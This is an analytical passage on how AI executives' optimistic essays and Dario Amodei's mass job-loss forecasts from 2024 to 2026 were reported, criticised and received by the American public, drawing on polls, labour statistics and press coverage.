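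People did not necessarily trust the government more. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 41 percent were confident in technology companies to manage AI in the public interest, and only 26 percent were confident in the federal government. In the Gallup and Knight Foundation survey, 84 percent of respondents had little or no trust in social media companies to decide what people may post, yet 55 percent preferred to leave those decisions to the companies and 44 percent to the government. The question that 82 percent of voters answered so firmly in 2023 was only about executives, and some of those voters would probably have been just as unhappy to leave AI to Congress.

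## Essays promising abundance, 2024 to mid-2025

Between September 2024 and July 2025, Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg published four essays about what people stood to gain from AI, each on the author's own website or his company's. Altman and Amodei had signed the statement on extinction risk a little over a year before the first essay appeared. Altman and Zuckerberg wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Amodei wrote about "powerful AI", which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

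| Essay | Date | Length (words, approximate) | Time scale | The company at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, "The Intelligence Age" | September 2024 | 1,000 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | OpenAI was closing a $6.6 billion funding round |
| Amodei, "Machines of Loving Grace" | October 2024 | 14,000 | Powerful AI perhaps by 2026, most benefits within 5 to 10 years of its arrival | Anthropic was reportedly seeking several billion dollars |
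| Altman, "The Gentle Singularity" | June 2025 | 1,600 | "Takeoff" already under way, great changes in the 2030s | OpenAI had announced a round of up to $40 billion |
| Zuckerberg, "Personal Superintelligence" | July 2025 | 600 | The rest of the decade is "decisive" | Meta was spending about $70 billion in a year, largely on AI |

### The promises

In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) bases nearly his whole argument on the observation that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, "got predictably better with scale", which he expects to continue. With enough chips and energy, he predicts, AI will first handle tasks such as coordinating someone's medical care, then help to build better AI, and eventually speed up all of science. He promises virtual tutors for children and a team of AI experts for each adult. He expects a repaired climate, a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics"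 to follow later. He calls for more infrastructure, warning that if society builds too little, AI will be a scarce resource "that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is much longer and explains more of its reasoning. He imagines millions of copies of a powerful AI running at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". But he thinks their progress would be limited because cells grow at their own pace, experiments have to be done in sequence, data may not exist, and laws and habits change slowly. So he rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world in days.

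His main forecast is that biology could make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, and many could have come years earlier, which suggests to him that talent is the bottleneck and that more of it could yield ten times as many discoveries. He writes that this might bring an end to nearly all natural infectious disease, at least 95 percent less cancer, cures for most mental illness and a lifespan of about 150 years.

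The factor of ten is the weakest step, because scientists who have already succeeded get more money and equipment, which may also explain why they succeed again. Amodei presents the figure as a guess. He expects to be wrong in the details and suggests that experts in each field write a better version.

Altman (2025) published "The Gentle Singularity" on his blog in June. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected AI to reach new insights in 2026 and robots to do useful physical work perhaps in 2027. He predicted that AI would speed up AI research, and robots would build more robots and data centres, until intelligence cost little more than the electricity to run it. Daily life would change less than these forecasts suggest, because people would still love their families and "swim in lakes". He asked the world to start discussing what limits to set on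 the technology.

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg reports "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and offers everyone a superintelligence of their own, to help them create things, have adventures and be better friends. It would know its owner "deeply", partly through glasses that see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears. He says unnamed competitors instead want to automate all valuable work and let humanity "live on a dole of its output". He asks nothing of his readers, but his plan depends on many of them wearing the glasses all day.

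Altman wrote more bluntly about job losses in his second essay than in his first. In September 2024 he wrote that most jobs would change more slowly than people expected, and that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. In June 2025 he predicted "whole classes of jobs going away". Both times he trusted people to find new things to do. The lamplighter example fairly shows how later generations see lost work, but it offers little to a 50-year-old who is losing that work. Zuckerberg mentions job losses only as something a different kind of superintelligence might cause. Amodei gives the subject the most space and admits he has no clear answer.

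### What the companies were selling

The political communication scholar David Karpf (2024), in *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word*, noted that OpenAI announced new funding at a valuation of $157 billion a week after Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age" appeared. The company was reportedly burning through $7 billion a year. Karpf concluded that its main product "isn't technology. It's stories." In *An AI Call to Arms*, M. G. Siegler, a former venture capitalist, wondered whether Altman had written the essay to help close the funding round, to get ahead of the backlash against it, or simply because he had some spare time.

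Amodei's essay met the same suspicion. The Verge's *Anthropic’s CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia* connected it to reports that Anthropic hoped to raise money at a valuation of $40 billion. A month later Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*, still put the company's value at $19 billion, so Anthropic had much to gain from enthusiastic investors. Amodei had anticipated the suspicion, and explains in the essay that he had rarely written about AI's benefits because companies that do so "can come off like propagandists", and because he thinks spending too much time "talking your book", an investors' phrase for praising what one owns, is bad for the soul.

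Altman's 2025 essay also matched his company's plans. Zeff (2025) observed in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year* that his essays often contain hints about OpenAI's next products. In September 2025 Altman followed the essay with a post about building a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and promised details of the financing later. He also had a personal interest in abundant energy as an investor in the nuclear fusion company Helion. In July 2022 he wrote on the same blog that Helion was on pace to get more energy out of fusion than it put in by 2024, but Helion did not meet that target.

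Zuckerberg published his letter hours before Meta reported its quarterly results, according to the journalist Hayden Field. AdNews' *Mark Zuckerberg reports ‘glimpses’ of AI systems improving themselves* (2025) puts the company's planned capital spending for the year at $66 billion to $72 billion. Meta was also hiring expensive researchers for a new superintelligence laboratory, and shareholders wanted to know what the money was for.

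The timing is only weak evidence that the essays were meant to attract investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were raising money, or preparing to, for most of this period, so an essay published in almost any month would have appeared close to a funding round. Investors putting in hundreds of millions of dollars can negotiate for weeks and examine the accounts, so a 1,000-word essay probably did not decide whether they invested. The essays may have mattered more to possible recruits and to officials who decide on power lines and chip exports. Altman and Amodei had also held similar views for years, which suggests they were sincere, though they could still have timed the essays to help with fundraising.

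### From essay to headline

Only one of the four essays has a published readership figure. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people had read "The Gentle Singularity" within ten months of its publication. That is a huge audience for a blog post, but Altman had written in January 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users, so at most one in 500 of them read the essay. The figure may well count page visits, and some visitors will have left after a paragraph or two. Nobody seems to have measured how many people encountered the essays through headlines, quotes or clips.

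The second-hand audience was probably far larger, and what it received depended on which sentence reporters picked. For "The Intelligence Age" they nearly all picked the same one: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". Altman had put an exclamation mark in brackets after it, so he can hardly have been surprised. He also added that it might take longer. The sentence then went through several versions:

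- Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*, kept the "could", and The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* kept the admission that it might take longer.
- SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way* (2024) had Altman stating that the world "will have" superintelligence in that time, though it mentioned further down that he allowed for delay.
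- Slashdot's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Anticipates Superintelligence In 'a Few Thousand Days'* (2024) explained that a thousand days is about 2.7 years, much sooner than the five years it attributed to most experts. But Altman wrote "a few thousand". Two thousand days from publication would end in early 2030 and three thousand in December 2032, both later than the experts' five years.
- Thomas Wheeler (2024), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, wrote three weeks later that superintelligence "may be unleashed on humanity" within that time. Altman's promise had become a warning.

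Several news outlets misreported Amodei's essay. The Verge listed uploading "your mind to the cloud" among the things he envisioned within 5 to 10 years. Amodei had written that mind uploading was probably possible in principle but likely to fall outside that period. Earlier in the essay, he had named uploaded minds as the sort of science fiction that stops people taking the subject seriously. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic CEO Channels His Inner Altman to Envision AI’s Promise* (2024) repeated the error, crediting The Verge, and Windows Central's *Cloud mind uploading?* put it in the headline. Quartz reported that Amodei thought "his AI company" could cure depression and end poverty. He had written about powerful AI in general, and had called it "dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world".

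Press coverage also dropped the qualifications in Zuckerberg's letter. He wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", meaning which models it gives away for others to run and modify. The Decoder's headline, *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI, signals caution on open source*, stayed close to his meaning. Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence* added in the headline that Zuckerberg "will no longer release the most powerful systems to the public", and opened with a claim by Meta's researchers that the systems had improved themselves "without human input". Zuckerberg had not mentioned a ban or an absence of human input.

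Executives try to manage how the media presents their essays and messages. Zuckerberg also released his message as a video on Facebook and Instagram, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg wants to give everyone their own personal superintelligence*, so he supplied the clip himself. Altman ended his February 2025 essay "Three Observations" with a footnote about OpenAI's contract with Microsoft because he expected journalists to "try to get clicks by writing something silly". By January 2026, Amodei was showing his next long essay to a news outlet before publication, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) discloses.

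Journalists and readers also edited the essays themselves. Within three days of the publication of Altman's "The Intelligence Age", the artist Ben Grosser (2024) blacked out most of its text in a work of the same title, leaving phrases such as "dramatically more", "much more" and "better with scale".

### How readers responded

Many commentators approved of the essays, often with reservations. Chris McKay, in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, admired Altman's certainty. He also mentioned that Ethan Mollick, a management professor who studies AI, had called the essay a victory lap and wondered if it was premature. The economics writer James Pethokoukis, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (Faster, Please!), treated the later essay as a serious attempt to inform and persuade people. He reminded readers that Altman was "hardly a disinterested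 observer" and asked whether the timeline was too short.

Amodei's reputation for caution helped him. In e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*, the lawyer Ralph Losey praised the essay as a breath of fresh air and stressed that Amodei "is not a salesman like Sam Altman, who frequently makes similar predictions". Losey evidently found a similar forecast more believable from a scientist known for his warnings. Sherwood News' *Another AI manifesto just dropped* was more critical, noting that Amodei had complained of other leaders' grandiosity before going "pretty big himself". Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei defended his record that summer, saying he thought Anthropic had often explained AI's benefits better than "some of the people who call themselves optimists", a group that includes Andreessen, who published a manifesto in 2023.

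The harshest reviews did not always match the texts. Ars Technica compared Altman's writing to "a teenager's first sci-fi novel" and read "The Gentle Singularity" as arguing that AI is all upside, although Altman predicts in it that some things "will go really wrong" and that many jobs will disappear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a more careful objection in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts, then argued that the essay reassures people that everything will be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman does list solving alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people want) as the first step, but he spends one paragraph on it and does not discuss what happens if it fails.

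The claim in Zuckerberg's letter that Meta's systems were improving themselves drew the most suspicion. Noor Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism, wrote that it was a fib, a very generous reading of events, or a sign that he was close to something enormous. The letter gives no example that would let a reader decide which.

Investors' reactions are hard to separate from other news. Meta's shares rose about 11 percent the day after the letter, but the company had also just reported much better results than analysts expected. Politicians seem to have paid the essays little attention. Wheeler, the former regulator, came closest to being an exception when he used Altman's forecast to argue that people had less and less time to prepare. Lawmakers had responded to Altman's Senate testimony in 2023 within minutes because he was there in person.

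### Who would share the gains

Critics often complain that the executives promise wealth for everyone without explaining how everyone would get it. Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, a reply to "The Gentle Singularity", grants that Altman's vision is appealing but says it does not address "how this technology will actually be distributed and controlled".

In both essays, Altman proposes sharing the benefits of AI through low prices. In 2024 he wanted computing to become cheaper so that AI would reach as many people as possible. In 2025 he wanted superintelligence to be "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Low prices are a good way to share a tool, as mobile phones have shown, but they do not replace a wage. A bookkeeper who distrusts the head of an AI company could rent a brilliant AI accountant for a few dollars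 a month, but so could all her clients, who would then have no reason to pay her. Everyone's monthly fees would go to whoever owned the AI and the chips.

Altman understood this problem and had proposed a solution. In a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything", he predicted that AI would shift power from workers to owners, and that without new policies "most people will end up worse off than they are today". He proposed taxing large companies and privately held land at 2.5 percent of their value each year and distributing the proceeds to every adult American. He also helped to fund a trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. In "Three Observations" he wrote that the balance between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and suggested a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. None of these ideas appears in "The Intelligence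 Age" or "The Gentle Singularity", where he mentions only "new policy ideas" that a richer world could consider. The complaint is therefore mostly right about those two essays. It is wrong about Altman himself, though few people who knew him from the headlines would have heard of the tax.

Amodei treats access and income separately. He says it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for poor countries. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, through vaccination campaigns, effective charities and simpler treatments. In rich countries, he relies on markets to lower prices and on voters to demand access.

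Amodei also describes a "dream scenario" in which poor economies grow by 20 percent a year and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 per person would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is about $13,000, so reaching it would take the full ten years. No large region has ever grown that fast for that long, and he says it will not happen by default.

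Amodei concedes the critics' point on income. He thinks that AI will at first do most of a job while people become more productive at the rest, but that it will eventually do everything more cheaply and "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He doubts that a universal basic income would be more than a small part of the solution. He also raises the possibility of an economy run by AI systems that distribute resources to humans according to rules derived from human values. In July 2026, *All Watched Over*, a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, associated this passage with the image of "an AI benevolent dictator". Amodei had written that all his suggestions had "tons of possible problems" and that some of the possible outcomes were exploitative.

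Zuckerberg's reference to a "dole" may have been aimed at ideas like these, though he named nobody. His own letter does not address wages or ownership. Each person would direct a superintelligence towards their own goals, but Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, would own the model and sell the glasses. Giving models away would loosen Meta's control. In 2024 Zuckerberg had called open source necessary so that power "isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number" of companies (Fortune, 2025), but a year later he promised to be careful about open source. He returned to the theme in a longer essay in August 2026. An advocate of open-source AI told Chan and Ortutay (2026) that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open.

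### Whether anyone could refuse

The other main objection is that the executives write as if AI's arrival were settled, which leaves readers nothing to do but adapt. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, made this objection in the magazine *Noema* in late 2025, arguing that once people accept that AGI is inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments", because a large enough future benefit can outweigh any present complaint.

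TechRadar reported that Altman had revealed AGI to be "now inevitable". "The Gentle Singularity" doesn't use the word "inevitable", but the summary is fair because the essay refers to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable", barring disaster, because powerful market forces drive it, while the risks "are not predetermined". He adds that many people doubt powerful AI will come soon or at all, and asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that it will. Zuckerberg calls it "an open question what we will direct superintelligence towards", which assumes that someone will build it.

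The authors invite the public to help decide only how to use AI and what limits to place on it, and none of the three asks whether the public wants superintelligence at all. Altman wants society to choose "broad bounds" for users. Amodei expects people to fight for democracy and fair access, and warns that they may lose.

Their best defence is that no single executive can decide for the whole industry. If OpenAI stopped, competitors such as Anthropic, Google or a Chinese company would carry on. But the men making this argument had more influence over the pace of AI than almost anyone else alive, and they were using it to go faster. Altman's first essay also undercuts the idea that the future is fixed. He describes the road to the Intelligence Age as "paved with compute, energy, and human will" and pleads for more chips and power, which he would not need to do if that future were bound to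 happen. Data centres need land, electricity and permits, and in much of the United States local officials and voters have some power to refuse them.

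## Predictions of mass job loss, May 2025 to mid-2026

In his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei admitted that he had no clear answer to how people would earn a living once AI could do most work more cheaply. In late May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. He returned to the subject repeatedly over the next year, and his wording changed. During that time, Americans became more convinced that AI would destroy jobs.

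### The Axios interview

Axios paraphrased Amodei as saying that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The widely repeated phrase "white-collar bloodbath" came from the Axios headline and appears in none of his quotations. His own words were calmer. He imagined a future in which cancer is cured, the budget is balanced, the economy grows by 10 percent a year, "and 20% of people don't have jobs".

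The forecast became more extreme as others repeated it. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, says Amodei predicted the loss of half of white-collar jobs and 20 percent unemployment. It omits his qualifier "entry-level" and the lower unemployment figure he gave.

Axios also described a possible sequence for the losses, in which employers would stop advertising new jobs, then stop replacing people who left, and finally give existing jobs to AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks on their own. Young people looking for a first job would therefore notice the change before it caused mass layoffs.

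Amodei said that AI companies had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He believed that most workers and lawmakers had no idea what was coming, and that people could choose their careers more carefully if they were warned. He knew this sounded odd from someone building the technology. He told Axios that critics would say he was "just hyping it up", and that he wanted them to ask what would follow if the warnings were right.

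### Warning or sales pitch

Critics responded within days. CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller* said that he is also a salesman. The columnist wrote that if the head of a soda company announced that better soda-making technology would ruin the world economy, people would think he was lying or had lost touch with reality. She pointed out that Amodei had cited no evidence for the figure of one half. He had also spoken just after Anthropic released a new version of Claude, and he profits if people think his product is inevitable and frighteningly powerful.

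The labour economist Aaron Sojourner told CNN that combining 10 percent growth with 20 percent unemployment would take a 30 percent jump in labour productivity (output per hour of work), compared with growth of 2 to 3 percent when computers spread in the 1980s and 1990s. His figure is about right if both changes happen in a single year. Output would rise to 110 percent of its old level while the employed share of the workforce fell from about 96 to 80 percent, and 1.10 ÷ (0.80 / 0.96) is 1.32. If output instead grew 10 percent a year for five years and unemployment reached 20 percent by the end, productivity would have to rise by about 14 percent a year, still several times faster than in the computer boom.

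People usually believe a warning more readily when it goes against the speaker's interests. A car maker who admits that his brakes fail has little reason to make it up. Amodei's forecast is harder to judge. It could lose him goodwill among students, who heard him admit that his company might take away their first jobs. But Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and the forecast could also win him contracts with finance directors, who heard that Claude might soon do the work of half their junior staff. We therefore can't tell from his interests whether he was being honest.

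Some critics accept that Amodei probably means what he says. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, did not think Amodei insincere, but called his next long essay partly a "novella-length marketing message" because caution about AI distinguishes Anthropic from its competitors. The New Republic argued that, genuine or not, such talk lets Amodei and Altman present themselves as people with special knowledge and a higher purpose. In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of *60 Minutes* told Amodei that some people called his warnings "safety theater". Amodei replied that Anthropic would sometimes be wrong but "we're calling it as best we can" (Reason, *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation*, 2025).

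By August 2026 Amodei also faced the opposite complaint. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gavin Baker, a technology investor, accused Amodei of turning the public against AI and making business harder for the whole industry. Both complaints could be true, since the voters who were frightened were mostly not the people buying Claude for their companies.

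In the Axios interview, Amodei did propose a policy that would cost his own company money. Under his "token tax", perhaps 3 percent of what AI companies earn from each use of their models would go to the government for redistribution. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, so the tax would have cost the company nearly $2 billion a year. Anthropic would pay nothing unless a legislature adopted the tax, but people selling a product rarely ask for a tax on their own sales.

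### Six weeks of normal job losses

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, questioned the size of the threat. Even if half of all entry-level white-collar jobs disappeared over five years, he told Reason, the loss would equal "only about six weeks of normal labor-market churn". ITIF repeated the claim on its website. Neither version includes the calculation, but official statistics allow a rough check.

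About 7.5 million American jobs disappear in an ordinary quarter as workplaces close or shrink, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is roughly 580,000 a week, or about 3.5 million in six weeks. Atkinson's comparison holds if the country has around 7 million entry-level white-collar jobs, but there is no official count. If there were 14 million, his six weeks would become twelve, which is still a small part of five years, so he seems to be right about the scale.

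The comparison is also misleading because employers normally create about as many jobs in a quarter as they cut, which is why few people notice the loss of 7.5 million. Amodei was predicting losses without replacements, so comparing them with normal turnover is a mistake.

However, Atkinson's arithmetic does reveal a gap in the forecast. The American workforce is about 170 million people, so 3.5 million more without work would raise unemployment only from about 4 percent to about 6. Reaching 10 percent would take roughly 10 million more unemployed people, and reaching 20 percent about 27 million. Losing half of the entry-level office jobs could not cause increases that large unless AI also displaced experienced workers or the first losses set off a recession.

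ITIF (2025) also points out that automation has never ended the demand for work, and that the share of jobs lost each quarter has drifted downwards for 30 years. Reason adds that fears like Amodei's rest on the "lump of labor" fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to do. That is a good answer to people who think machines simply use up jobs, but Amodei's worry is that AI might also do whatever new work appears. ITIF's data end in 2024, before the period he was talking about, and the think tank itself suggests watching what happens next.

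### What other executives answered

Jensen Huang of Nvidia was the most persistent critic among the executives. In Paris in June 2025, he said he "pretty much" disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says (Fortune, 2025). He also claimed that Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Huang was putting words in Amodei's mouth (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*). A month later, Huang ruled out massive job losses unless "the world runs out of ideas" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Jensen Huang says AI isn't likely to cause mass layoffs*).

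In May 2026 Huang went further, saying that some chief executives had a "God complex" and that their warnings could create shortages of critical workers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). Presumably he meant that students would avoid occupations they had heard were doomed. He may be right, because a survey that month by CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026) found that four in ten students had considered changing their field of study because of AI. But Huang had as much at stake as Amodei, since Nvidia earns most of its money from data centres and a frightened public might stop companies from building them.

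The entrepreneur Mark Cuban wrote in reply that America once had more than two million secretaries, as well as separate staff to take dictation. He called them the original displaced office workers and expected new companies to increase total employment again.

Other executives' views were closer to Amodei's than this public argument suggests, and he was unusual mainly in giving a figure for unemployment. Axios wrote that several had privately told its reporters they shared his fear. In January 2025 Zuckerberg said Meta would probably have an AI that year that could do the work of a mid-level engineer, and in June Altman wrote of "whole classes of jobs going away".

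### How the forecast changed

Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of about 20,000 words on the dangers of AI, in January 2026. Axios quoted his prediction that AI "will disrupt" half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The earlier version of this prediction used "could" instead of "will" and "wipe out" instead of "disrupt", which might mean only that the jobs change. Kahn and most headline writers took it to mean that the jobs would disappear. The rest of the essay supports their reading, because Amodei calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and fears that it will create a lasting underclass who have no work or earn very little.

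He also wrote more about remedies than he had in 2025. He wanted AI companies to steer business customers towards doing more with the same staff, though he conceded that the market would produce some job cuts anyway. He called for progressive taxation and advised billionaires to support a good version, because otherwise they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". He wrote that Anthropic's founders had promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

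Dario Amodei sounded more hopeful in May 2026. Sitting beside JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon at an Anthropic press briefing on financial services in New York, he talked about the Jevons paradox. The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Amodei said that, in the same way, if AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and each worker produces ten times as much. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, treated this as a change of story.

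Whether the paradox saves jobs depends on demand. Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of a bookkeeper's work. She can then spend all her time on the other 10 percent and serve ten times as many clients. Every bookkeeper keeps her job only if clients want ten times as much bookkeeping. If lower prices only quadruple demand, four bookkeepers in ten are enough. New kinds of work may emerge for the other six, but that takes time. Amodei added almost at once that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "this big disruption". Dimon trusted capitalism to create new jobs, though he admitted that this does not always help a town that loses its factory.

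Five weeks later, on 10 June, Amodei was gloomier again in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He saw "a decent possibility" that AI would cause "significant enduring job loss" whatever anyone did, and thought this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He denied trying to be a "prophet of doom". In a footnote he wrote that the pace of AI may overwhelm the Jevons paradox, and referred readers for the reasons to his January essay, published months before he brought up the paradox in New York.

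Lichtenberg had offered two explanations for Amodei's hopeful tone in May. Amodei might have changed his mind, or talk of a bloodbath might have become too damaging while Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. The June essay makes a change of mind less likely. From January to June, Amodei kept the same main argument, that AI can replace human thinking in general and is arriving too fast for the usual adjustments. He mostly changed which part he stressed.

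He also stopped giving a number. The June essay neither repeats nor withdraws the figure of one half. Its wording is harder to test, because hardly anything could prove "a decent possibility" wrong, whereas anyone can check in 2030 whether half of the entry-level office jobs have gone. In a policy framework for displaced workers released with the essay, Anthropic (2026) is similarly cautious and expects "some amount of displacement, though we cannot say how much".

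The framework matches policies to the unemployment rate, which was then 4.3 percent:

- At about 5 percent, the government would give Americans investment accounts, partly funded with shares in AI companies. It would also top up the wages of people who had to take worse-paid jobs, and give tax credits to employers who kept and redeployed their staff.
- At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and pay for more retraining. Anthropic would also support rules to slow the pace at which companies replace workers, provided they applied to every firm.
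- At some higher, "unprecedented" level, it would provide lasting support such as a basic income.

Anthropic also says, "We are not seeking job displacement." It promised an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic effects and $150 million for a fellowship programme (Huamani, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Axios expected the June proposals to bring new accusations that Anthropic used frightening scenarios as a "marketing ploy" (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

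In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published evidence that did not fit the forecast. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June. It had risen no faster among people whose tasks Claude often automates than among others, although hiring of young people in such jobs had slowed. McCrory's findings do not refute Amodei's forecast, whose five-year period runs until 2030, but they count against the idea that everyone at Anthropic was coordinating their statements to make the product look powerful. In September the company set out three scenarios for the American job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem,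 2026) put the one-in-five figure in its headline, with a period of four years.

### What Americans came to expect

Most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs well before Amodei spoke to Axios, and more of them expected it a year later. The longest comparison comes from Pew, which asked 3,488 adults on its probability panel in June 2026 what AI would do to jobs over the next 20 years. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71 percent expected fewer jobs and 5 percent expected more. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found almost the same share expecting fewer jobs in March, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* compares the March poll with Quinnipiac's figures from a year earlier.

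| What people expect | Earlier (%) | 2026 (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs, all adults | 64 (2024) | 71 | McClain and Park |
| Fewer jobs, ages 18 to 29 | 61 (2024) | 73 | McClain and Park |
| Fewer jobs, ages 65 and over | 58 (2024) | 63 | McClain and Park |
| Fewer job opportunities | 56 (April 2025) | 70 | Government Technology |
| AI will make their own job obsolete | 21 (2025) | 30 | Government Technology |

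Most of these people may not have been predicting anything close to 20 percent unemployment. Someone who expects a slight fall in jobs by 2046 gives Pew the same answer as someone who expects a catastrophe. People also worry far more about jobs in general than about their own.

Many young adults think the losses have already begun. In a Generation Lab poll of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, conducted for Axios in the summer of 2026, 27 percent believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. The share who had lost jobs themselves could be much smaller. If one person in 100 had lost a job to AI, and each respondent would hear about it if it happened to any of 30 acquaintances, the chance that at least one of those 31 people, including the respondent, had lost a job would be 1 − 0.99³¹, or about 27 percent. The true share could be even lower than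 one in 100, because respondents were reporting what they believed, and people who lose a job seldom know exactly why.

### Whether the warnings caused the fear

Others shared Baker's view that the executives had frightened people. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) states that alarming headlines and predictions of a "bloodbath" were "clearly influencing the bad vibes", but it does not mention that an Axios headline had introduced the word. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026) also links the public's fear to AI leaders' remarks. The timing fits this view, since Quinnipiac's earlier poll came a month before the interview and its later one ten months after.

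But much of the fear predates the forecast. Pew found in 2021 that job loss was already one of the main reasons Americans gave for worrying about AI. General concern about AI then rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has barely changed since. It was 51 percent in 2024, before the forecast, and 52 percent in June 2026, more than a year after it. In April 2026, half of Americans did not know who the man who made the forecast was, so if it changed their minds, they must have heard it without his name.

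They were also hearing similar things from other people. In the same season as the interview, *The New York Times* wrote that for some graduates "the A.I. job apocalypse may already be here", according to Thompson's *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*. In February 2026 the technology executive Jack Dorsey laid off about 4,000 people, nearly half of his staff, and said AI had made the cuts possible, according to America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market*. A Yale University study described in Rogelberg (2026), *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, raised the suspicion that some employers were blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice called "AI-washing". Whether the employer was telling the truth may not matter for public opinion, because a worker who hears that AI replaced 4,000 people will worry either way.

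Young people also had trouble finding work, so they could learn that entry-level jobs were scarce without hearing it from a chief executive. In the Generation Lab poll, 78 percent said it would be somewhat or very difficult to find a job if they were looking. AI was probably part of the reason. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the least exposed ones. Fortune (2026) lists other causes, including tariffs, the war in Iran and overhiring after the pandemic.

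People could also judge AI by using it. Most young adults had used ChatGPT in the month before the poll, and over half of the workers surveyed by CNBC and SurveyMonkey thought AI would eventually do at least part of their job as well as they could. Someone who sees a chatbot do hours of work in a minute may reach Amodei's conclusion without hearing it from him.

Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause. In June 2026 he rejected the idea that AI needed "better marketing" and wrote that people "correctly perceive that its risks are real". In August he told Baker that the problem was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", and that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. This explanation suits him because it absolves him of blame for frightening people, but the older polls support part of it.

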